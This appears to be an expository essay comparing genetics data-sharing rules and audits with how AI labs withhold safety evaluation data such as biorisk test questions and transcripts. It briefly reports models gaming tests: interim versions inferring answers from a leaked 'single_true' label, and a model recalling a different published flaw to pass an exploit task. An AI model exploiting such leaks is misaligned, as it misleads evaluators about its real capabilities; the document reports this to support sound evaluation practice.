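# Genetics Data-Sharing Rules and Norms as a Model for Withheld AI Safety Evaluation Data

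## What data availability means and why AI labs withhold test data

Data availability is the share of published datasets that readers can obtain in a form fit for reanalysis. Geneticists usually make data available through a public archive. A researcher uploads DNA sequences, receives an accession number (a permanent identifier for that dataset), and prints it in the paper. Anyone who doubts a result can use the number to download the sequences and run the analysis again. *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2022* describes one such archive, which is free to use and had existed for 40 years at the time of writing.

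When companies release an AI model, they often publish a model report, also called a system card or model card, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) defines as public documentation of the developer's safety testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed at each of five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has not published them.

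GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on that test, or 38 of 60 questions. If every refusal and deliberately incomplete answer counts as a success, the score rises to 90.00%, or 54 of 60. The expert baseline is 80%, or 48 of 60, so the model matches the experts only if it could have correctly answered at least ten of the 16 questions it did not fully answer. It may have been able to, but outside readers cannot examine those 16 questions to judge for themselves.

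Whether the rules and habits behind open genetic data could help with a withheld AI safety test depends on what "available" means and why the test is private. The near-100% sharing rate that makes genetics look like a model also does not hold for the whole field. It comes from *When Data Sharing Gets Close to 100%*, in which Anagnostou, Capocasa and colleagues (2015) counted only datasets of ancient human DNA. They found lower rates in other branches of genetics.

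### Available, findable and reusable

Anagnostou and colleagues counted a dataset as shared only if the researchers had released it in a format that allowed new analysis, along with some minimum information, such as where or when the sampled person lived. If a paper gave an accession number, the team used it to check whether the data were there. A paper that printed only statistics derived from the data counted as withholding. By that rule, an AI model report that gives a score without the questions and answers behind it would also count as withholding.

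A dataset can pass such a test and still be hard to use, which is why data specialists separate several properties. The standard list is the one that Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016), in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, put forward: data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *Biomedical Data Repository Concepts and Management Principles* spells the terms out. Findable data have a permanent identifier, a description and an entry in an index that people can search. The description is the metadata: information about the dataset's origin, size, format and conditions of use. Reusable data come with an accurate and detailed description, a clear licence and a history of where they came from, and they meet the standards of their field. (Interoperable, the least relevant of the four here, means that the data use common formats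 and vocabularies, so that software can combine them with other data.)

Data that require a login or approval can still count as "accessible", and the metadata should stay up after the data themselves have gone. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that an owner of highly sensitive data who publishes rich metadata and clear rules for requesting access has gone a long way towards meeting the principles, even without publishing the data.

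The definition of findability does not require OpenAI to publish any of the test's 60 questions. The system card already supplies some of the metadata: the number of questions, the format, the subject, the partner and the expert baseline. But its entry on the test has no permanent identifier and gives no procedure for qualified people to apply to see the contents.

Ancient DNA data are often openly available, but some are difficult to use safely. A sequencing machine reads the DNA in an old bone as many short fragments, called reads. Some come from the dead person and many from microbes. *Improving data archiving practices in ancient genomics* (Bergström 2024) describes laboratories that deposited only the reads matching a reference genome. The archive automatically converts these files into the format normally used for raw reads, so someone who downloads one later may believe it contains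 every read. The bone's age and where it was found may appear in the paper but not in the archive's searchable fields. Public data on ancient microbial DNA were not necessarily findable, so researchers in that field compiled a separate catalogue of samples, described in *Community-curated and standardised metadata of published ancient metagenomic samples with AncientMetagenomeDir*.

### What a safety evaluation consists of

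The evaluation dataset consists of the test's questions or tasks, reference answers and scoring rules. The evaluation record is everything the evaluator keeps about one use of the test, including the dataset. The example in the table is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The settings come from SecureBio's own run of the test, and the other details come from OpenAI's account of running it on GPT-6 Astra.

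| Part of the record | What it holds | In the virology test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions or tasks | What the model receives | 322 laboratory problems, some with an image |
| Reference answers | What counts as correct | The true statements among the four to ten listed under each problem |
| Scoring rules | How answers turn into a score | Credit only for choosing every true statement and no false one |
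| Model settings | Version, safeguards, tools, reasoning effort | A pre-release version, with the filters used in production switched off |
| Transcripts | The full log of what the model was given, wrote and did | One log for each attempt at each problem |
| Scores | The result | 55.78%, or 63.11% after adjusting for refusals |
| Description | How the evaluator built and checked the test | Virologists of PhD level, some still candidates, wrote and reviewed the problems |

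Readers usually see the last two rows and parts of the others, but a change in any row can change the score. SecureBio also tested GPT-6 Astra on these problems and got 57.8%, which excludes questions the model refused. The model therefore has three correct published scores on the same test.

Developers also disagree about which score should cause concern. OpenAI compares its models with an expert near the 80th percentile, who gets about 31% of the virology problems right. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses the average expert, who gets 22.1% right.

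Settings can even change which model scores higher. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning modes. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 under the new one. Anthropic does not think these differences matter for the risk, which seems right given how small they are. But a reader who did not know which version produced the scores could not tell which model did better. Several scores in Anthropic's biology section come from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, so they do not exactly describe the model that customers use.

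Of everything in the record, only the transcripts show how a model reached its answer. One OpenAI test gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Exactly one did, a fact the test designers withheld from the model. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim versions of the model had worked this out from a label in the test's software that contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason. An outsider with only the results table would have seen 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.6% for its predecessor, with no sign of the leaked hint.

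It is less obvious who holds this material than in genetics, where the people who write the paper have usually produced the sequences. Developers write some tests, and outside evaluators bring others. For example, the security company Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra on its own collections of hacking tasks and published the results separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Academics also contribute, sometimes by lending laboratory results they have not yet published. Government institutes evaluate models too, and several belong to the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators on what to report.

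Several of these parties often develop a single test together. Anthropic developed two long virology tasks with SecureBio and two companies, Deloitte and Signature Science. A rule requiring Anthropic to deposit those tasks might therefore cover material that Anthropic only partly owns.

### Three reasons for keeping test data private

The AAIMES Network says evaluators should start from maximum transparency and then decide deliberately what to withhold. Its reasons for withholding are essentially hazard and contamination. It does not list commercial confidentiality, but this is clearly also a reason in practice.

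**Hazard.** An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may have to include detailed questions and correct answers about building weapons, and publishing them could give a reader uplift, meaning extra ability to cause harm. The amount of uplift is an empirical question and surely varies from test to test.

The risk of publishing test data varies even within a single record. SecureBio tests whether models can design DNA fragments that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. OpenAI reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen to earn full credit on both of the test's criteria, although reviewers were unsure that it would work in practice. Describing the task in a sentence, as here, poses little danger, but publishing the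 transcript of that answer could be much more dangerous. So a developer could have good grounds for withholding a test's transcripts but not its questions, or the reverse.

For hazardous datasets, the AAIMES Network recommends publishing how the evaluator built and validated the data, with metadata and perhaps invented examples, and sharing the contents only with vetted people who need them. Methods for breaking a model's safeguards can go privately to the developer or to a government institute. Some hazards are also temporary. OpenAI is withholding the names of software in which its models found previously unknown security flaws, because the makers have not yet had time to fix them. Much of that reason will no longer apply once the makers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the updates.

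**Test-set contamination** occurs when a model's training data includes test questions. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, so a published test may well end up in the next model's training data, and that model can then recall answers instead of working them out. OpenAI suspects a form of this in GPT-6 Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a public test built from known flaws in a browser component. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that to break in.

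Genetics does not have this problem, because a genome is as informative after a thousand people have read it as before, whereas a test loses value once the models it is meant to measure have seen it. The two customs can conflict. One of OpenAI's newer tests requires the model to predict how well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals, and compares the predictions with an academic collaborator's unpublished measurements. If that collaborator follows the custom of the field and releases the measurements with a paper, the test will no longer be a test of unseen data.

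People can read test questions without doing damage as long as the text stays out of training sets, so the remedy has little to do with vetting readers. The AAIMES Network suggests publishing part of a test and withholding the rest as a control. It adds that the withheld part has to be large, because a developer could use the published questions to generate similar ones and train on those, though how large is still disputed. Another option is to keep writing new questions, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench using flaws that became known only after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended.

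**Commercial confidentiality.** Some test data belong to a company that sells them or earns money from what they reveal. OpenAI drew one test from an unpublished protein dataset owned by Velocity Bio, which generates laboratory measurements for drug discovery. The company might not want these measurements in a public archive even if they are harmless, so a safety committee's finding that they are harmless would not settle whether to release them. The usual business remedies are a licence, a fee, a confidentiality agreement with an auditor, or a contract that sets a release date from the start.

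All three reasons can apply to one dataset, and they probably all apply to the 60 questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI addresses contamination, describing the set as uncontaminated and unpublished. The hazard can be inferred from the questions, which focus on the points where someone making a biological weapon would get stuck. Gryphon may also have rights in the questions it helped write, though the system card does not discuss this.

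If Gryphon consented, an examiner with a background in biosecurity could read the questions under a confidentiality agreement without making the hazard or the contamination appreciably worse. Publishing half of the questions would be a standard way to deal with contamination, but it would handle the hazard badly. OpenAI is considering retiring the test because models may have reached the top of what it can measure. If it does, the questions will no longer need to be secret to protect the score, but they will be just as hazardous to publish.

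## How often geneticists make their data available

The near-100% sharing rate for ancient human DNA comes from a study of 162 papers published between 1988 and 2013. Anagnostou and colleagues found the papers by searching PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and extracted 207 datasets from them. Researchers had shared 202 of the datasets, or 97.6%, with a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points.

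To pass, a dataset had to include each individual's genetic results. If a study examined two kinds of genetic marker on the Y chromosome, for example, readers also had to be able to tell which results came from the same person. Of the five datasets that failed, four contained only statistics and one did not meet this second requirement.

Two experienced researchers checked each paper independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. If a paper gave no accession number, they searched for its title in GenBank, the American counterpart of the European Nucleotide Archive. These checks make the count fairly trustworthy for what it measures.

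It does not measure how well anyone archived the data. The team also recorded where each shared dataset was. If a dataset was in several places, they counted only the best one for long-term access, so the datasets in the first row below were available nowhere better. (The halves come from datasets whose two kinds of marker were in different places.)

| Best place to find the data | Datasets | Share of the 202 |
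| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of the article | 116.5 | 57.7% |
| Supplementary material | 48 | 23.8% |
| Primary database, such as GenBank | 36.5 | 18.1% |
| Downloadable file on another website | 1 | 0.5% |

A table printed in an article is available, but a search of the archives will not find it. Someone who wants to combine it with 50 others has to find each article and copy out the numbers.

Part of the reason is that the archives could not take much of the data. They accepted DNA sequences, but every Y-chromosome dataset in the study consisted of single letters at chosen positions or the lengths of repeated stretches, and none was in a primary database. Archive use began to rise in 2006 for mitochondrial DNA (a small separate genome inherited from the mother) and in 2011 for most other DNA, as laboratories adopted methods that produced far more sequence than a journal could print. By 2013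 databases were the most common place to share data. A low archiving rate can therefore mean that no suitable archive exists. The same may be true of AI transcripts, which come in many formats.

### The same test on DNA from living people

In *Mine, Yours, Ours?* (2012), Milia, Congiu and colleagues had already run almost the same test on research into human genetic variation. They examined 543 datasets of mitochondrial and Y-chromosome DNA from 508 papers indexed between 2008 and 2011. For 23.2% of the datasets, the full data were not in the paper, its supplements or any database the paper named.

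The team then e-mailed the authors up to three times over three weeks to ask for the missing data, without mentioning that they were studying data sharing. They counted it as a refusal if an author demanded co-authorship or a detailed account of the planned use before sending anything. In nine papers, the authors had promised data on request, and the team received it for seven. That is too few papers to say much about such promises in general. Among the other 117 cases, 29 requests succeeded. After these requests, 16.6% of the datasets were still unavailable.

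The two studies used such similar rules that their rates can be compared directly. Anagnostou and colleagues recalculated their ancient DNA rate for the same years and two kinds of DNA as Milia and colleagues, and got 96.8%. The counts in Milia and colleagues give rates of 86.1% for forensic genetics, 79.2% for evolutionary genetics and 63.7% for medical genetics. The gap between ancient DNA and forensic genetics could be due to chance, but the gaps between ancient DNA and the other two fields are statistically significant.

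Evolutionary geneticists shared their data less often than ancient DNA researchers, but when they did share, they archived it better, mostly in databases and supplementary files.

In the 2012 study, researchers in evolutionary and forensic genetics had released 2,719 of 2,730 complete mitochondrial sequences (99.6%), while researchers in medical genetics had released 263 of 1,752 (15.0%). GenBank accepts these sequences from anyone at no charge, so a missing archive or a difficult format cannot explain the gap. Patients' privacy is an obvious possible explanation, but these counts do not show whether it is the cause.

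Milia and colleagues also estimated the resources used to produce the withheld data, based on the number of sequencing-machine runs each dataset needed. Here they counted data as shared if authors had promised it on request and then sent it, which left 21.9% of the datasets classed as withheld. Those datasets had used between 29.8% and 32.9% of the resources. The method is rough, but it suggests that the withheld datasets took more resources than average to produce, which can't be seen from a simple count of datasets.

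### Sequences and gene-expression data

Near-complete sharing also occurs outside ancient DNA research. Noor, Zimmerman and Teeter (2006), in *Data Sharing*, looked at recent papers in six journals that required authors to put DNA sequences in GenBank. They searched the archive by gene, species and author, as any scientist would. Depending on the journal, between 3% and 15% of the studies had never submitted their sequences. Between 3% and 20% of the papers lacked accession numbers, so some authors had deposited their data without telling readers where to find them.

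Noor and colleagues suspected that many of these authors had forgotten to submit their sequences and did so after publication, when they remembered or were reminded. If so, papers with no sequences in GenBank should be newer on average than papers that lack only the accession number, because their authors have had less time to fix the mistake. They were newer in the one journal for which the team had a full year of issues, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.08).

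Sharing rates were much lower for gene-expression microarray data, which also had standard archives. These microarrays measure how active thousands of genes are in a sample of cells. Piwowar (2011), in *Who Shares?*, used software to find 11,603 articles from 2000 to 2009 that appeared to have produced such data, then checked whether either of the two main archives had an entry linked to each article. Linked entries existed for 2,901 articles (25%). The rate rose from under 5% in 2001 to between 30% and 35% in 2007–2009.

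These figures are too low, because the software missed some shared datasets. An earlier evaluation had found that it locates about 77% of publicly available datasets, so Piwowar divided 35% by 0.77 and estimated that about 45% of recent studies had shared their data. The true rate may be slightly higher, because about one in ten of the articles probably had not produced microarray data and so had none to share.

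Piwowar chose microarrays because researchers had given unusually strong encouragement and support to sharing this kind of data. Even so, more than half of the recent studies apparently had not shared their data. Studies of cancer and studies of human subjects were the least likely to share. These results are not quite comparable with those for GenBank, because all six journals in the 2006 study required deposit, while Piwowar's sample included journals with every kind of policy.

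By 2012, there was reason to think that geneticists shared short sequences well and other data less well. Newer technology did not obviously improve sharing. *The emerging complexity of Open Science* (Anagnostou, Capocasa and colleagues, 2021) reports a pilot study of data covering much more of the genome. The sharing rate was 73.0% in genomic anthropology, which uses DNA to study the history and adaptation of human populations, and 32.4% in human genomics.

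Anagnostou and colleagues also graded the data on whether people could find, use and assess them. Both fields did well on the first two, but only a minority of the studies supplied everything an outsider would need to assess the data. In 2012, several of the same researchers had described work on human genetic variation as a potential forerunner in data sharing. The pilot led them to question whether human genomics deserved that reputation.

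### Genome-wide association studies

A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in those with a given disease or trait. Its main product is a table called the summary statistics, which gives the size of the association, its uncertainty and a p-value for every variant tested. The table contains no individual's genome, its format is fairly simple, and other researchers can easily reuse it. If genetics as a whole had a strong habit of sharing data, these tables should be widely shared.

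Most papers reporting genome-wide association studies have not shared their full summary statistics. Thelwall, Munafò and colleagues (2020), in *Is useful research data usually shared?*, checked 1,799 articles from 2010 and 2017 and found 314 that reported new human studies of this kind. Only 41 of them (13%) said where to get the full summary statistics, though the share rose from 3% in 2010 to 23% in 2017. The team did not count a list of the strongest associations as sharing, because a variant that falls short of statistical significance in one study may reach it when researchers combine several.

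Of the 41 articles that shared data, 29 required readers to get permission from the authors or from an archive with an approval process. Only 12, or 4% of the 314, put the data online for anyone to access without a login. Thelwall and colleagues generally accepted statements that data was available with permission, so the 13% may include some articles whose data readers could not actually get.

*Sharing GWAS summary statistics results in more citations* (Reales and Wallace, 2023) examined 5,756 publications from the GWAS Catalog, a public curated database, and found downloadable summary statistics there for 604 (10.5%). In 2021 the rate was about 21%. Because researchers might have posted their data elsewhere, Reales and Wallace manually checked 353 papers from two leading journals that appeared not to share data. Twenty-four linked to full statistics on another website, and five had links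 that were dead or led to no data. The rest offered incomplete data, controlled access (release only to approved applicants who accept conditions of use) or nothing. A text search of 3,317 other papers found more that shared data and brought the overall rate to 14.26%.

A year later, Cerezo, Sollis and colleagues (2024) reported in *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog* that full summary statistics were available for 66% of the journal-published studies in the same database. This figure counts analyses, whereas Reales and Wallace counted papers, and the catalogue held 108,850 analyses from only 6,921 publications. Most of the apparent increase comes from this difference, though sharing has probably continued to rise.

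One paper can now report thousands of analyses, each on a different protein or other molecule in the blood. Analyses of molecular measurements made up 82% of what curators added in 2023. If one paper shares 1,000 analyses and nine other papers withhold one each, only 10% of the papers have shared their data, but more than 99% of the analyses are available. Cerezo and colleagues' figure is reasonable for a user looking for data on a particular trait, who may care more about analyses than about papers, but it is a poor measure of how many research teams share.

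Anyone who counts disclosures by AI labs will have to make the same choice about what to count. A single model report can cover dozens of tests. A lab that published one large harmless test suite and withheld several small dangerous ones could have a very high disclosure rate by question but a low one by test.

### Why half of recent ancient DNA archives are incomplete

The definition of "data" matters at least as much as the unit. Bergström examined 42 studies of ancient DNA published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* between 2021 and 2023. All 42 had archived sequencing reads, but only 20 had archived every read from the sequencing machine. The other 22 had archived only the reads that matched a reference genome.

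This probably doesn't contradict the 97.6% figure or show that standards collapsed after 2013, because the two studies looked at different stages of the data. Software aligns the reads to the reference genome, and researchers use the reads that match to work out the genotypes, the variants each individual carried. Anagnostou and colleagues asked whether a reader could get the final results for each individual, and they stated that their "data" came from processing raw data. Bergström asked whether a reader could get all the reads.

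A study that archives only aligned reads would probably pass the first test, since readers can derive each individual's genotypes from them, but it fails the second. Bergström also accepts that the vast majority of ancient DNA studies share data in some form, citing the 2015 count.

Discarding reads that don't match the reference genome biases the remaining data towards it, because reads that differ from the reference are more likely to fail to match. Later researchers can align the raw reads again with better software or a different reference, but no method can undo the bias if those reads are unavailable. Researchers have also found ancient pathogens among the unmatched reads in older published data.

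Of the 22 studies without raw reads, 17 also appeared to have removed aligned reads that were short or matched poorly. Bergström argues that removing these reads saves little storage space and prevents later users from choosing their own thresholds.

A comparable AI archive would hold a model's final answers without the transcripts. Readers could use it to recompute the score, but they could not have seen the leaked hint in OpenAI's protein-binding test.

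Other faults had to do with labelling. In 15 of the 42 studies, the number of samples in the archive did not match the number in the paper. Eleven studies added data on samples that earlier work had already sequenced, and all 11 registered them as new samples instead of reusing the existing accession numbers. Someone who pooled the data could count one skeleton twice. None of the 42 met every criterion of good practice. (Bergström opened only the first file or two from each study to check the formats, so problems elsewhere in a deposit could have escaped notice.)

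People who compile ancient genomes report better availability, though they describe similar problems with the files. *The Allen Ancient DNA Resource (AADR)* (Mallick, Micco and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's collection, which passed 10,000 ancient individuals at the end of 2022. It states that raw sequence data are fully available in public archives for more than 99% of individuals with published genome-wide data. It cites the 2015 count for this, which is odd because that study stopped at 2013, did not require raw data and found only 18.1% of shared datasets in primary databases. The 99% figure may instead rest on the team's own experience collecting the data.

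Mallick and colleagues seem to use "raw" more loosely than Bergström does, because their raw data include files of aligned reads. They also report that some laboratories had masked or cut off the ends of the reads. The ends carry much of the chemical damage that shows DNA to be old, so losing them makes it harder for others to rule out contamination from a living person. The team processes each individual's data by hand before adding it to the collection, and sometimes asks authors for files in another format.

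### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on other kinds of DNA has found gaps of about the same size. *Tier-based standards for FAIR sequence data and metadata sharing in microbiome research* (Kim, Lavrinienko and colleagues, 2025) graded 2,929 papers on human gut microbes from 2003 to 2023. It estimated that 45.2% of them did not meet the minimum standard, which was an accession number leading to raw sequences that anyone could download for free. Only 8.0% reached the top grade, which also required the analysis code and details of the laboratory method.

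The papers were graded by software, which agreed with the team's hand grading of 284 papers 97.2% of the time on whether a paper met the minimum. Its accuracy in telling the grades apart was only 84.0%, so the 45.2% is more reliable than the 8.0%. The sample included only papers whose licences allowed automated downloading of the full text. Authors who publish that way may be more open than most, in which case geneticists as a whole would share data somewhat less often than these figures suggest.

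Kim and colleagues also looked at how researchers had described their samples in 42 of the archived datasets. The descriptions used 220 different fields, but only 16 were filled in for every study. Even the sample's name appeared under seven different headings. These differences make it hard for a computer to combine the datasets, even though each may make sense to the people who deposited it.

Trying to reuse data is a stricter test of availability than checking that a file exists. *Integrated Reanalysis of Global Riverine Fish eDNA Datasets Shows Robustness and Congruence* (2026) combines studies that identify the fish in a river from traces of DNA in the water. Of 42 published studies, 17 had no raw sequences available, and another four had released the sequences without the short tags that show which sample each one came from, so half of the studies were unusable. The researchers had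 found studies partly through social media and their own contacts, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026) is a recent example of partial release. It reports new data from 10,016 individuals. The aligned sequences are in the European Nucleotide Archive without restrictions, along with each person's estimated date and broad region (one of five). The researchers are holding back the site names, exact locations and cultural details for later papers. In case those papers do not appear in reasonable time, they have deposited the full tables under an embargo that ends in 2041.

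This would presumably count as shared under the 2015 rules, which asked for a location or a date. It is enough to check the study's conclusions about natural selection, but an archaeologist who wants to know who was buried in which grave may have to wait 15 years.

### What the rates can be used for

The studies differ so much in what they counted that ranking fields by their headline rates would be a mistake.

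| Study | Unit | What counted as available | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anagnostou and colleagues (2015) | Dataset | Results for each individual, in print or online | 97.6% |
| Milia and colleagues | Dataset | Much the same | 76.8%, or 83.4% after e-mails |
| Noor and colleagues | Paper | Sequences in GenBank | 3% to 15% missing, by journal |
| Piwowar | Paper | A linked entry in one of two archives | 25%, or about 45% for recent papers after correction |
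| Thelwall and colleagues | Paper | A stated source for full results, including on request | 13% |
| Reales and Wallace | Paper | Full results, free to download | 10.5%, or 14.26% with other websites |
| Cerezo and colleagues | Analysis | Full results in the catalogue or its sources | 66% |
| Bergström | Study | All reads from the machine | 47.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Paper | Accession number and raw sequences | 54.8% |

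Several kinds of dataset would count as shared under one of these definitions but not another. Results printed in an article counted as shared in the 2015 study, but Piwowar's software would not have detected them. Thelwall and colleagues counted an association study with controlled access as sharing, while Reales and Wallace counted it as withholding. If Anagnostou and colleagues had accepted only primary databases, their sharing rate would have been about 18% instead of 97.6%. The 2.1-point margin of error doesn't cover this difference of about 80 points, because it accounts only for chance in which datasets were found.

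Comparisons are much safer within one study or between studies that use the same rules. From such comparisons, it seems fairly clear that ancient DNA researchers shared data more often than evolutionary and medical geneticists in 2008–2011, and that sharing of microarray data and association results rose over time from a very low level.

Several factors could explain why ancient DNA data is shared so often. The people it concerns are long dead, which removes most of the privacy problem. The bones are scarce, and sampling destroys part of them. The early field had a reputation for contaminated results, so researchers had a reason to show their data. Journals' rules and the small size of the datasets may also have helped. Ancient DNA differs from medical genetics in all these ways, so comparing their sharing rates can't show which factors matter. The rise in sharing over time in Piwowar's data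 could likewise reflect stricter journals, better archives or a change of habit.

The counts also cover only published papers. Ancient DNA laboratories often screen many bones and publish data only from those with usable DNA. One hepatitis B study that Bergström describes screened 7,918 human samples and reported data from 137. In 23 of the 42 studies in the audit, the researchers did not seem to have archived data from samples they left out of the analysis. Bergström thinks most ancient genome sequencing data may never have become public. A field can therefore have a sharing rate near 100% while much of the data it produces remains unpublished. Similarly, an AI lab could release the data behind every test in its model reports without disclosing the tests it ran but left out.

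## What happens when journals require data deposit

The best way to see how much journals' rules matter is to compare journals that publish the same kind of data under different rules. The strictest common rule is a deposit mandate, which requires authors to put their data in an archive before the journal will publish their paper. Some journals also require a data availability statement, a passage in the paper where authors state where the data are and how to get them.

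Vines and colleagues (2013), in *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, compared 229 papers from 12 journals. The papers were published in 2011 or 2012 and used STRUCTURE, a program that sorts individuals into genetically similar groups. Its input is a small table of each individual's genetic markers, which is easy to put online. The team left out papers that used DNA sequences and, where a journal's policy was new, papers submitted before the policy took effect. They then looked for each paper's table in the journal's supplementary files and in online archives such as Dryad, which holds data from ecology and evolution.

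Four of the journals had no archiving policy, and four encouraged sharing without strictly requiring deposit. The other four brought a common text, the Joint Data Archiving Policy, into force in early 2011. It allows authors to publish only if they put the data supporting their results in a suitable public archive. *Enforcing public data archiving policies in academic publishing* (Sholler, Ram and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the template, which lets authors keep the data closed for up to a year after publication. Editors can also grant exceptions for sensitive information, such as data on human subjects or the locations of endangered species. Two of these journals, *Molecular Ecology* and *Heredity*, also required a data availability statement.

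| Policy | Journals | Papers with data online | Odds compared with no policy (95% interval) | Rate implied by a 5% baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 of 88 (3%) | 1 | 5% |
| Recommendation | 4 | 10 of 89 (11%) | 3.6 (0.96 to 13.6) | 16% |
| Mandate | 2 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 17 (3.7 to 79.6) | 47% |
| Mandate and statement | 2 | 34 of 35 (97%) | 974 (97.9 to 9,698.8) | 98% |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 5% of papers have their data online when a journal has no policy. The odds are then 5 to 95, or about 0.053. A recommendation multiplies the odds by 3.6, to 0.19, which is a rate of 16% (0.19 divided by 1.19). The same steps give 47% for a mandate and 98% for a mandate with a statement. The interval for the recommendation's multiplier includes 1, so the recommendation may have had no effect.

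In the actual counts, the share of papers with data online was about 28 times higher, at 97% instead of 3%. *Public Data Archiving in Ecology and Evolution* (Roche, Kruuk and colleagues, 2015) described the result as a nearly 1,000-fold increase in archiving, which confuses the odds ratio of 974 with the increase in the share of papers with data online.

The ratio is also very imprecise because it depends on just one dataset missing under a mandate with a statement and three datasets found under no policy. One more missing dataset in the first group would have cut the ratio by about half, and none missing would have made it infinite.

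The standard formula shows how much one dataset matters. The variance of the logarithm of an odds ratio is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts behind it:

1/34 + 1/1 + 1/3 + 1/86 ≈ 1.37

The single missing dataset contributes 1 of the 1.37. This calculation gives an odds ratio of about 975 and an interval of about 98 to 9,700, almost exactly as published. (It assumes 86 papers without data in the no-policy group, where the published table has 85. The extra paper would also explain why the table adds up to 228 papers instead of 229.)

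The imprecision matters less in practice than it seems because, with a 5% baseline, even the low end of the interval implies that 84% of papers would have their data online. The high end implies 99.8%. A bigger worry is that the interval appears to make almost no allowance for differences between journals, even though 28 of the 35 papers came from *Molecular Ecology*.

### Whether the mandates caused the difference

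Journals that adopt mandates may differ from other journals in ways that also affect sharing. In this sample they were more prestigious, with an average impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) of 5.0, compared with 2.2 for the journals with no policy.

To check whether prestige explained the result, Vines and colleagues looked at papers from 2010, before the mandates, in *Evolution*, *Heredity* and the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. None of the 27 eligible papers had archived data. After the mandates, 13 of 23 papers in the same three journals had data online. Their impact factors had barely changed, so prestige can't explain the jump. (The team left out *Molecular Ecology* because it already recommended archiving in 2010.)

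Other changes at about the same time could also have increased data sharing. Dryad was new, and in 2011 the US National Science Foundation began requiring the researchers it funded to plan how they would preserve their data. But authors in the four journals without a policy could use Dryad too, and hardly any had their data online, so it is fairly likely that the mandates caused most of the increase.

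However, journals may have adopted mandates because their authors were ready for them. Sholler and colleagues interviewed 20 editors and other staff connected with ten journals in ecology and evolution. Editors described the move from voluntary to compulsory archiving as a small step and said they had met little resistance. One editor recalled only one author in two years who had refused to release data because of papers still to be written. A mandate might achieve less in a field where most researchers object to it.

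The evidence that the statement adds something is weaker. It compares two journals with two others, which may have differed in how carefully they enforced the rules. Vines worked in the editorial office of *Molecular Ecology*, so that journal may have been unusually attentive. A statement also makes data easier to find. Noor and colleagues found that some authors deposit data in GenBank without telling readers where, and an auditor could miss such a deposit. The gap between 34 of 35 and 6 of 16 is too large to be due to chance, but better enforcement and easier searching could explain some of it.

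### Asking authors for the data

Many journals ask authors to provide data on request instead of depositing it. Vines and colleagues tested this by e-mailing requests for the data from 57 papers in two of the journals that recommended archiving. They wrote up to three times over three weeks and obtained 59% of the datasets, after an average of 7.7 days. For about half of the papers they had to write more than once, and for 29% they never got a reply. One author had already lost the data. Some authors were upset by the requests, particularly when reminded of the journal's policy.

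Including these datasets and the ones already online, a persistent reader could have got data for 41 of the 64 papers in the two journals (64%), compared with the 11% whose data were already online. But the papers were at most about two years old, and authors change jobs and lose files. Federer (2022), in *Long-term availability of data associated with articles in PLOS ONE*, cites a later study, also led by Vines, in which success in getting data from authors fell by 17% for each year since publication.

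Whether a reader can get the data needed to check a result can also depend on who asks. In *The Dawn of Open Access to Phylogenetic Data*, Magee, May and Moore (2014) randomly divided requests to 163 authors among themselves. One was a professor, one a graduate student and one an undergraduate. The professor was about four times as likely as the graduate student to receive a complete dataset. There was only one person in each role, so the difference could be because the professor knew more of the authors.

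### Mandates in other fields

An earlier study by Piwowar and Chapman, which Vines and colleagues cite, looked at 397 microarray datasets from 20 journals. About 20% of the datasets from journals with no policy were online, compared with just over 30% from journals with a weak policy and more than 50% from journals with a strong one. Recommendations seem to have worked slightly better for microarray data than in most other fields.

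Cancer research provides a harder test, because its data often come from patients. Hamilton, Page and colleagues (2022), in *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available*, examined a random sample of 306 papers published in 235 journals in 2019. The odds of sharing data were 9.5 times as high under a mandate covering all data as under no policy (95% interval 3.26 to 30.85), and 3.5 times as high under a mandate covering only some kinds of data or study. Under a policy that only encouraged sharing, the odds were 1.1 times as high (95% interval 0.41 to 3.14), so there was no sign that encouragement worked.

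Although the odds ratio was 9.5, data were available for only 14 of the 29 papers under a full mandate (48%). The ratio is high because the rate without a policy was only about 9%. Hamilton and colleagues recorded journals' policies 4 to 14 months after the papers came out, so some of the other 15 papers may have appeared before their journal had a mandate. Patients' privacy doesn't clearly explain the low rate, since researchers whose studies had no human participants were no more likely to share their data.

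Requiring data availability statements also had less effect in this sample. Authors supplied a statement in 45 of the 51 papers where the journal required one, a much higher rate of compliance than with the mandates. The odds of sharing were 2.4 times higher when a journal required a statement, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the team controlled for the journal's data policy. This makes sense, because authors can meet the requirement by truthfully stating that the data are unavailable.

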